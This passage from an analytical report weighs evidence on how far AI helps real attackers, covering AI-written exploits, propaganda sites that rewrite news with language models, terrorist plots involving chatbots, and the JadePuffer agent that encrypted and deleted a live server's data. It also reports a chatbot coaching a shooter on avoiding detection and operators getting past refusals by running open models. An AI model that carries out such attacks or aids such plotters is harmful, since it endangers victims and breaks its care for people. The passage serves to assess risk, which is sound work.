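Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it had no log of their requests. It inferred the use of AI from the exploit, which contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, as a model's code often does. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google says it has high confidence that AI supported both steps. It adds that the flaw was a mistake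 in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and traditional scanners tend to miss.

The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them too. The case is therefore strong evidence that criminals can develop such an exploit with AI, but it adds little to any estimate of harm.

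More autonomous attacks followed. Google's researchers described attackers whose AI agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026 is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports the tracker's main case, in which the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Such tools are fast but leave obvious traces.

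Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) dates the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, known as JadePuffer, to July 2026.

A series of firsts shows that attackers' methods are advancing, but not how common the new methods are. Google's May report also says that attackers most often use language models as ordinary people do, to look things up and solve technical problems. Happe and colleagues read abuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and similarly found that attackers used models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. Some of the reports they read date from 2025 or earlier, so their summary may already understate what the most advanced groups do.

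### Finding flaws and using them

Counts of software flaws offer a check that does not depend on an AI company's logs. If AI makes flaws much easier to find, and the difficulty of finding them had limited attackers, attackers should now be exploiting many more.

AI has made security flaws easier to find. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. By another count, the total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, some of the increase is because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, so more flaws get one.

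VulnCheck put the share of recorded flaws that are exploited at about 1.4 per cent, and Cornelißen describes that share as stable. A stable share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 per cent, 100,222 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, while the same share of the 2025 total would be about 670.

The half-year figures are more informative. VulnCheck's *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation between January and June 2026. It reports this as 1.4 per cent of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The 495 can include flaws published before 2026, so the percentage is not strictly the share of newly published flaws that were exploited. It implies that about 35,000 flaws were published in those six months. If half of the 2025 flaws were published in the first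 half of that year, the number published rose by nearly 50 per cent, while the number newly exploited rose by only about 8 per cent, from roughly 460 to 495.

A large increase in known flaws led to few extra attacks in that period, which suggests that finding flaws was not what mainly limited attackers. An attacker also has to write a reliable exploit, find victims who have not updated the software, and have a reason to prefer the new flaw to the thousands of older ones that still work. Also, many of the people searching for flaws with AI are defenders, who report what they find so that somebody can fix it.

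What happened after June is less clear. If the ratio stayed at 1.4 per cent until mid-November, attackers began exploiting about 900 more flaws in four and a half months, or about 200 a month, compared with about 80 before. But the figure quoted in November may be the half-year figure repeated, in which case there was no such jump.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.2), about the same share as for all flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the VulnCheck researcher Garrity takes this as evidence that AI is so far more likely to help defenders. But the 1,061 flaws are mostly ones that defenders found and reported. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI keeps quiet about it, so it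 enters the statistics only if somebody catches him using it, and even then investigators may not realise that AI was involved.

AI may help attackers more at a later step, turning a published flaw into a working exploit before victims install the fix. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025, about 11 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month. Google's total is much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two must count exploitation differently, but Google's rise is much steeper. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already public, not to a surge in zero-days.

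In one case from February 2026, an AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week, which is faster than many organisations install updates. It is not known whether the attackers also used AI. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but says only that AI may be making it easier for attackers to turn known flaws into exploits.

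According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* finds that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, in line with the two previous years. Faster exploit-writing should show most clearly in that number.

Counting the exploits that people post online would not measure attackers' abilities any better. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. Fake exploits written by AI had become common for well-known flaws, and the most common reason VulnCheck rejected an entry was that it contained no exploit code.

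### What the records miss

Company logs don't cover attackers' use of open-weight models that they run themselves. This gap was minor until recently because such models were too weak to hack autonomously, but Happe and colleagues cite research in which small local models achieved competitive results. Attackers also divide their work between models. The Chinese-language users OpenAI banned had been looking into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not tell whether they did. Each company may therefore see only a few harmless-looking pieces of an attack.

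Attackers can also remove the signs that they used AI. Google recognised the AI-written zero-day partly by its comments and its invented severity score. If the criminals had deleted these, analysts might have recorded the exploit as human work. OpenAI describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers saw as a sign of AI writing. Company records probably undercount the attackers who use AI and make attackers look clumsier than they are.

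Commercial interests could distort the reports in either direction. A dramatic case advertises a company's vigilance and the power of its model, while a finding that the model gave attackers nothing new protects the company from blame and regulation. Google and VulnCheck also have a commercial interest because they sell information about threats. These interests affect which cases companies publish and how they describe them, though they don't make the reports false. Happe and colleagues note that neutral statistics on the use of language models are scarce. Anthropic also gave some results from the 832 accounts to the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, so agreement between Anthropic's report and Verizon's is not independent confirmation.

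The most serious obstacle to estimating uplift is that the logs record attacks made with AI but no matching attacks made without it. This would be true even if every log were complete and public. Of the 560 people who asked Claude for help with malicious software, some would otherwise have written it themselves, some would have bought it and some would have given up. Only the last group adds to the number of attackers, and nobody knows how large it is. GTG-1002 relied on open-source tools that a human team could have operated, but nobody knows how many of the 30 targets such a team would have reached in the same time.

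Investigators could roughly estimate how much AI helps real attackers by following known groups over time. If a ransomware gang starts using an AI agent in March, they could compare its victims per month before and after, then compare that change with the change for gangs that had not adopted one. The estimate would be rough because the gangs that adopt AI first may be the ones that were already growing, and because a banned group can switch to another model within days.

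## Observed use in influence operations and in terrorism

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared one propaganda operation before and after it adopted AI. DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website posing as an American news outlet, used to copy articles almost word for word from other sites. On 20 September 2023 it began using a language model to rewrite them. The researchers found that its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, and that its articles were about as persuasive as before.

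### A website before and after AI

The operators revealed the switch by accident when an article published that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and including those months in the baseline would have made the increase look larger, so they used the busier months before the slump.

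The slump also suggests that something else at the site may have been changing, such as its staff or budget. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and they had no similar site without AI to compare it with.

An increase this large is surprising because copying an article already takes almost no work. The site had probably been short of suitable articles. Without AI, it could copy only from outlets whose slant already fitted, chiefly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. AI let it take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the hostility to Ukraine or to Democrats that the operators wanted. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite. An experiment that tests only how well a model writes would miss both the larger supply of usable articles and the help in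 choosing among them.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure doesn't quite show this. They calculated how much each article mixed topics and averaged the results, so a site that published on 28 topics, one per article, would have scored zero. The site's wider choice of sources is better evidence for their claim.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 US adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Human writers at partisan outlets wrote the older articles, which makes them a realistic baseline, and U for persuasion against that baseline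 was about 1.

Nobody measured how many more people the extra articles reached. The site's most successful story was a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and they think the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine. If so, AI gave the site 2.4 times as much of this supporting material, but its effect on the stories that spread is unknown.

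### Instructions left in the text

A later French-language campaign by Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, used a similar method on a larger scale. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 articles from 84 Storm-1516 websites, some of which impersonated well-known French news outlets. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and the security firm Recorded Future had already identified the campaign.

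Icard and colleagues found traces of the operators' instructions on 50 of the 84 sites. One article contained the model's checklist of ten instructions, with a report on whether it had followed each one. They included rewriting the source article in French, removing references to other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents and praising Vladimir Putin. Other articles contained remarks about what the source text did not mention, or claims that the writer was an expert with 30 years of experience.

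The traces appeared in 238 articles, or 9 per cent of the total. The count is approximate because a language model searched for the traces and nobody checked its results against human judgements. In 42 of the articles the only trace was stray English, and some of it, such as an invitation to subscribe, may have come from website templates.

To find out which model the operators used, Icard and colleagues relied on the tendency of language models to change AI-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They gave seven models the propaganda and a set of ordinary French newspaper articles, and scored each rewrite for similarity to the original:

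Similarity = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Recorded Future suspected three open-weight models from the Llama 3 family. As expected, all three changed the propaganda less than they changed the newspaper articles. But so did two models that nobody had suspected, and one of them, from the French company Mistral, showed the largest difference. The results are consistent with the use of Llama 3 but don't establish it.

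Researchers learned about the method because the operators published text without reading it and left traces of AI in it. Icard and colleagues warn that an article without such traces may still have been written by AI.

Williams and colleagues tested whether AI text could pass as human, and Olejnik graded how well models stayed in character. The people behind these French sites didn't delete a checklist, so they apparently cared little about either. A prototype that scores well on such tests may therefore offer an improvement that some propagandists don't think they need.

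### The same batch of posts, very different audiences

Company reports add some evidence about audience size. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Views of these six posts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

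The first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The figures support this, though followers don't explain the whole gap in views. The first account had about 725 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views. It got roughly one view for every four followers, while the second got one for every 15. Wording, timing or the platform's ranking of posts could account for the rest.

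The same model produced all six posts in the same few seconds, but their audiences ranged from dozens of people to the population of a small city. The case shows that a grade for the text alone can predict little about how many people a post will reach. It was not an experiment, though, because the six posts had different texts. Separating the effect of the text from that of the account would require posting the same text from both accounts.

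Good text may matter more when an editor has to accept it. OpenAI describes two other campaigns that had little success on social media but got articles into real news outlets. One, probably from Russia, placed articles on African news sites, many under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. The other defended an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina. Its operators mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and had ChatGPT produce articles in Argentinian Spanish. They may not know Spanish, in which case ChatGPT could have removed a real obstacle. OpenAI could not confirm how the Argentinian outlets came to accept the articles, so payment or personal contacts may have mattered as much as the quality of the text.

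OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads but not whether people believe it. The scale runs from 1, for activity that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. The two campaigns reached the low end of Category 4, meaning that mainstream media had picked up their material. The Rybar network had far more followers but reached only the top of Category 3.

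### An operation that went ahead after a refusal

The largest operation in the February report barely depended on ChatGPT. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help.

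The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. This shows that the uplift from one company's model was close to zero at the planning stage, but it is weaker evidence about the uplift from AI in general, because the operators had other models. One account posted five cartoons of Takaichi and labelled four of them as AI-generated, and OpenAI found no sign that its own models had made them.

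The user's reports describe a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". OpenAI infers that the effort employs at least hundreds of people and runs thousands of fake accounts. One report mentions 300 operators in a single province, who had experimented with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. They still needed hundreds of staff, which suggests that AI had not removed most of the work, although nobody knows how many they would have needed without it.

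The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. More broadly, the user recorded over 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) attracted more than 300 shares or comments.

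Some of the other work aimed to silence particular people, so views are a poor measure of it. According to the user, operators spread a false obituary of a living dissident with photographs of a gravestone, filed thousands of complaints to get another dissident's account restricted, and posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a third. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these claims, and the second dissident's account was restricted. OpenAI could not verify other claims, including that some targets had stopped posting. The claims come from progress reports, whose author had reason to make the work sound successful.

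None of the propaganda prototypes tested harassment. Their builders assumed that a propagandist wants to persuade a large audience, so they measured how human the text sounded or how far opinions moved. A campaign that drives one critic offline would score zero on all of those measures. The builders' assumption is a case of mirror-imaging, and here it leads to an underestimate of how much AI helps real attackers.

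Two later reports describe smaller operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, covers two Chinese campaigns, one blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs and technology policy. The operators of the first also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which is part of the work that the propaganda-factory prototype left out. Most of the posts still drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in Category 1. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in this subject, but reporting that hostile propaganda failed does not obviously serve that interest.

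OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake research institute with a website, a list of famous experts and an index that rated countries' sovereignty in Russia's favour. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site. They copied most of the site's articles from elsewhere on the internet, including 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked. Copying real scholarship is already an effective way to make a website look scholarly, and a model could hardly improve on it. Typical posts drew few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

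### Creators in India and defenders in Taiwan

AI companies see requests but rarely learn why people made them. Interviews can fill some of that gap. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they spoke to defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

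Defenders in both places had prepared tools and training to detect deepfakes, meaning realistic false images or recordings of candidates, but they saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious. One consultant made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and said the image still conveyed its message. Creators feared prosecution for defamation, and those with a known name or a popular page also feared losing business if caught deceiving people.

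A foreign government or an anonymous troll network has little to fear from Indian courts and can replace an account that loses its reputation. Technical limits were also weak, because people with some skill got around refusals by running open models themselves.

Daepp and colleagues found that AI helped most with working in more languages, turning text into video, and avoiding detection. One influencer explained that paid posters used to give themselves away by publishing identical captions, and that ChatGPT varied the captions enough to prevent this. People still did the posting, because labour was cheap. Defenders in Taiwan used to recognise Chinese operations by mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones, but AI is removing that clue.

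The influencer's description is relevant to Olejnik's suggestion that platforms could recognise AI accounts by their excessive consistency. That might work against one persona that always sounds the same, but it would work less well against someone who uses a model to make a hundred accounts sound different.

The interviews probably understate deception. People who secretly make illegal deepfakes are unlikely to discuss them with researchers, and Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, where the main concern was covert foreign activity. The interviews also took place more than two years ago, when convincing video was harder to make. Daepp and colleagues' explanation of why creators held back should remain accurate longer than their finding about how often deepfakes appeared, because better models do not change defamation law.

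### What violent plotters asked chatbots

Evidence about terrorists' use of AI comes mainly from police, prosecutors and courts. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research organisation in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) focuses on planning and excludes propaganda.

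Plotters used chatbots in eleven plots, but this does not show that the chatbots helped them. Many people now use chatbots for what they once looked up with a search engine. If 60 per cent of an age group uses chatbots, about 60 per cent of the plotters in that group will have chatbot records, even if the answers never helped anyone.

The table lists five cases in which investigators, litigants or former members have described AI use. Most of the claims are allegations that no court has yet tested.

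| Case | What people reportedly wanted from AI | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Car bombing in Delhi, November 2025 | Information about explosives and improvised rockets | Indian investigators |
| Bomb found at a Florida air base | Help for a suspect leaving the country | US prosecutors |
| School shooting in British Columbia, February 2026 | Conversation about violence, advice on avoiding detection | A lawsuit quoting chat logs |
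| Suspected school plot in Montreal, August 2026 | Planning, details not released | Canadian police |
| Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group | Stronger explosives, better tactics | Members and former members |

The Delhi case has received the most dramatic headlines. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that investigators accused one member of an al-Qaeda offshoot of researching rockets with ChatGPT and testing them in forests. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists online. But a car bomb killed the 11 people who died, and neither account establishes that the rocket research contributed to it, so ChatGPT may have played no part in the deaths. The accused was also the group's engineer, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

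In the Florida case, prosecutors say the suspect's sister asked ChatGPT how to get a Chinese visa, according to The Blaze's *Suspect consults ChatGPT after brother allegedly plants bomb*. AI had nothing to do with the weapon, and a search engine would have answered the visa question just as well, so the uplift was probably close to zero. A database that recorded only "bomb plot, used ChatGPT" would put this case in the same category as the one in Delhi.

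The British Columbia case involves a kind of help that the trials of technical skill do not measure. Eight months before the attacker killed eight people, OpenAI closed her account for discussing gun violence, and she opened another. AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, the chatbot repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of violence and coached her on avoiding detection. If conversations like these make a person more likely to attack, AI raises N, the number of attempts, without teaching anyone how to build a weapon. However, plaintiffs in a lawsuit will quote the most damaging passages, and nobody can know whether the attacker would have acted without these conversations.

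The best evidence of routine use comes from Boko Haram. ICCT describes interviews by a Cambridge University project in which militants said they used chatbots a lot, and reports that jihadist groups train their regional affiliates to use AI. Such a group already has weapons and experienced fighters, so it can use a small improvement immediately. However, the militants' belief that AI helps them doesn't show how much it does.

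Researchers and officials have also tested chatbots directly. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and a third of the models gave answers it judged useful to terrorists. These exercises are prototypes rather than observed use, but the headlines make it easy to confuse the two, as happened with PromptLock.

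Criminal cases overrepresent plotters whose chat histories a company stored, because prosecutors can obtain those histories. Chatbots might also make some plots easier to stop, if the company notices and reports suspicious chats. That would reduce uplift, but a test that measures only the quality of a chatbot's answers can't detect the reduction.

### Why the lack of biological attacks proves little

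None of the five cases involves a biological weapon. Some former members of Boko Haram said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but a researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* said its use of AI "remains conventional". The absence of biological attacks is weak evidence that the biology trials and prototypes have exaggerated the danger.

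Suppose that each of n independent attempts has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If something has not happened in 100 attempts, its true chance per attempt could still be as high as about 3 per cent, though it may be far lower or even zero.

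The closest thing to a record of biological attacks is for ricin, a poison from castor beans. An analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made crude preparations of very low purity. Zero cases in 40 plots gives an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the chance that a plot causes mass casualties. This bound is uncertain because the plots differed widely and police stopped some of them before they could have succeeded.

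Most of those plots also predate chatbots, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show what happens when a plotter has a model that could explain why a preparation failed. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so even a perfect record for ricin would be weak evidence about a contagious virus.

For biological attacks with AI, n is unknown, and the bound depends almost entirely on it. The table assumes that a successful attack would kill a million people, a figure invented for illustration.

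| Attempts with AI, none successful | Upper bound on the chance of success | Upper bound on expected deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Deciding what counts as an attempt is difficult. Perhaps thousands of people have asked a chatbot an alarming question about a pathogen. Very few will have bought equipment, and fewer still will have worked for months to produce something. Counting every question as an attempt makes n large and the bound reassuringly small, but most of those people were never going to attack anyone. If only serious efforts count, n might be five or zero, and with zero attempts the record contains no information about p.

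Investigators also miss some genuine attempts that fail. A successful large-scale attack would be obvious, but someone whose cultures died in a garage has no reason to tell anyone. The known n is therefore too small and the calculated bound too high. Counting idle questions as attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same, and neither is likely here. Ten plotters who follow the same wrong advice from the same model are closer to one independent attempt than to ten. A new model that corrects the advice could raise the chance of success for all later plotters, and earlier failures would then be out of date as evidence of that chance. Models from 2026 already give more accurate advice than those in the Active Site trial.

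A record with no successful attacks is even less informative about uplift. If nobody has succeeded with or without AI, the ratio U is zero divided by zero. The true chance of success per attempt could have risen a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a few dozen attempts would almost certainly all fail, both before and after the increase.

Counting years instead of attempts avoids having to define an attempt, but the result is no more useful. By the same reasoning, no events in T years gives an upper bound of about 3/T events a year. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so four years without a catastrophic attack using AI are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year, which hardly anyone believes. The forecasters' final estimate in the Active Site survey was a 0.2 per cent chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Lowering the upper bound to that level from the historical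 record alone would take 1,500 years without an outbreak, with the technology unchanged.

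## Prototypes compared with the attacks that followed

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described a real attack that resembled Ransomware 3.0, the prototype the NYU team had published about ten months earlier. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls the attack the first documented case in which a language model ran a whole extortion operation. The model encrypted data on a live server and demanded a ransom, but it did not keep the key needed to restore the data.

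### The JadePuffer attack

Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to whoever ran the attack, though many accounts use it for the AI agent. The agent broke into a machine open to the internet through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched that machine for passwords and access keys, then attacked a separate production server that held databases and the settings of other software.

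The agent created an administrator account but could not log in. It sent a correction 31 seconds after the failed login, and the next attempt succeeded 11 seconds later. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had copied the data elsewhere first, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

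The encryption key appeared once in a command's output, and the agent neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. A copy of the key might survive in the operator's logs, because the agent must have received some output to react to its errors, but nothing suggests that the operator planned to use it.

The payment details were doubtful too. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note often appears as an example in programming guides, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a ransom would have gone to a stranger, or whether the operator controlled the wallet.

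*The AI Ransomware That Couldn't Get Paid* (2026), an opinion piece in Insurance Journal, argues that paying could not have worked, however closely a victim followed the instructions. Paying could not have recovered the victim's data, but it might still have made money for the operator if the wallet was the operator's and a frightened company paid before learning that no key existed.

### Who directed the agent

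*AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that no human was at the keyboard. Sysdig's evidence is that the code contained explanations of the kind models write by habit, and that the agent corrected specific errors faster than a person could have. The agent also sent more than 600 distinct commands in a short period and acted on text that only a reader who understood it would have acted on. This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands and responded to the results. It is weak evidence about who set the goal, because Clark had no access to the operator's instructions.

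The agent logged in to the production database with root credentials, which give full control, but Sysdig never saw it obtain them. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark later clarified that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. If the initial credentials included the root credentials, a person did what may have been the hardest part of reaching the database. The NYU team similarly started its program inside the victim's computer.

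Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports an objection from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. Walton says a human still directed the model, and looked unskilled because nobody made sure the key was stored. He also says the operator gave no Bitcoin address of their own, whereas Clark leaves open whether the address in the note was the operator's.

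Sysdig and Expel both accept that a person launched the attack. They differ mainly over whether "end-to-end" should cover choosing the victim and preparing the attack. Walton meant to calm fears of machines that pick their own targets. But if he is right that the operator was an amateur, then an amateur wrecked a production server. That would imply a large uplift from AI, unless the amateur had bought or been given the credentials.

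Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports that the security company NCC Group thought the activity may have been a proof of concept, and that the loss of the key may have been intentional or a mistake. If the operator was only testing the agent, the lost key is poor evidence of incompetence.

Sysdig sells software that detects this kind of intrusion, and Clark's advice to readers includes using such software, so the company gains from a frightening story. That does not make the story false, and Sysdig published technical traces that other firms can look for. But according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356): JADEPUFFER*, most of what is known about the attack comes from Sysdig, which has not named the victim.

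The first machine may have been a decoy. Clark never says so, but he refers to "planted" text and a "captured artifact". The machine also still had the same flaw when the operator returned after Sysdig's report, though an ordinary owner would probably have fixed it by then. Breaking into a decoy would show little about how well the agent would do against a defended company. The production server seems to have belonged to a real victim, but Clark reconstructs the damage there largely from commands captured on the first machine.

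### The second attack

Within three weeks of Sysdig's first report, the operator attacked the same Langflow machine again. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, links the attacks by the contact address shared by both ransom notes. This time the agent brought a finished ransomware program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE. It looks for about 180 file types, including AI models and their training data. It also protects the encryption key in a way that lets the operator recover it, so a victim who paid could get the files back.

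When the agent failed to download the program, it spent about five and a half minutes writing and revising six scripts until it found a way to run the program. Clark does not report how many files were encrypted, and he found no evidence of stolen data. If the machine was a decoy, probably nobody lost anything.

The operator fixed the first attack's main weakness by having the model deliver a prepared program in the second attack, instead of writing the encryption code as it went. The NYU results suggest this was sensible, since the smaller model's encryption code rarely followed the intended method.

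In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, the NYU researchers had said that traditional campaigns, unlike their prototype, need skilled developers, custom malware and substantial infrastructure. JadePuffer's operator was using custom malware again within weeks. Nobody outside the operation knows whether a person or a model wrote the malware, so AI may still have saved the operator a lot of work.

### Ransomware 3.0 and JadePuffer side by side

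| | Ransomware 3.0 | JadePuffer, first attack | JadePuffer, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Assumed | Known flaw, then credentials of unknown origin | Same flaw, same machine |
| Where the model ran | Separate from the program on the victim's machine | Unknown, probably outside the victim's network | Unknown, probably outside the victim's network |
| Operator's skill | Expert researchers | Disputed | Unknown, but better equipped |
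| Autonomy | Model carried out tasks that people had defined | Model chose and corrected its steps; a person chose the victim | Model found a way to run prepared ransomware |
| Target | Planted files on three test machines | Settings and databases on a live server | AI models and many other files |
| Ability to collect money | Not tested | Doubtful address, no key to offer | Key recoverable, no payment reported |
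| Damage | None outside the laboratory | 1,342 records encrypted, databases deleted | Not reported |

The prototype correctly showed that a model could write attack code during an attack, fix it after an error and decide what to damage. Destruction was one of the three options the NYU team gave its model. The team's detailed results also pointed to unreliable encryption as a problem, although the press coverage did not.

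The NYU prototype did not include the move from one machine to another, because each test involved a single computer. It also searched for sensitive documents, such as tax returns, that could make a ransom note more threatening, while JadePuffer went for records that other software needs to run. Losing such records can hurt a company even if they contain no secrets. A company that prepared for the NYU design might watch for a program on its own machines contacting a language model, but JadePuffer's commands seem to have arrived from outside, so there may have been no such contact to detect.

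The phrase "without human involvement" overstated what the prototype did and would also overstate what JadePuffer did. The NYU team also expected automation to make smaller victims profitable, but neither JadePuffer attack is known to have earned any money.

Neither case measures uplift. Clark writes that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to the cost of running an agent, but he also mentions older database extortion campaigns that used the same contact addresses across thousands of victims. Criminals could therefore already attack exposed databases on a large scale without an agent. AI probably added little to the last step, deleting data and leaving a note. It may have added more to the earlier steps, where the agent had to handle unfamiliar software and unexpected errors, but nobody has compared its success rate there with that of an ordinary script or a human intruder.

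Two cases from November 2026 suggest that established criminals use agents under closer supervision. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a server left open by an affiliate of the Rhysida gang, a criminal who carries out attacks with the gang's software. The agent did reconnaissance, worked on tools and kept notes on each victim so that a new session could continue where the last one ended. The affiliate chose the targets and approved sensitive actions. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, attributes a ransomware attack on schools partly to a person and partly to an agent. In both cases, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a model did much of the work and a person kept some control.

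### The same comparison for propaganda and biology

The propaganda prototypes accurately reflected the quality of AI writing in real propaganda. In the 2024 election test, the best models passed as human slightly more often than human writers did, and DCWeekly's propaganda was about as persuasive after the site adopted AI as before. DCWeekly began using AI in September 2023, before the election test appeared, so its case supports the test's finding but is not a successful prediction.

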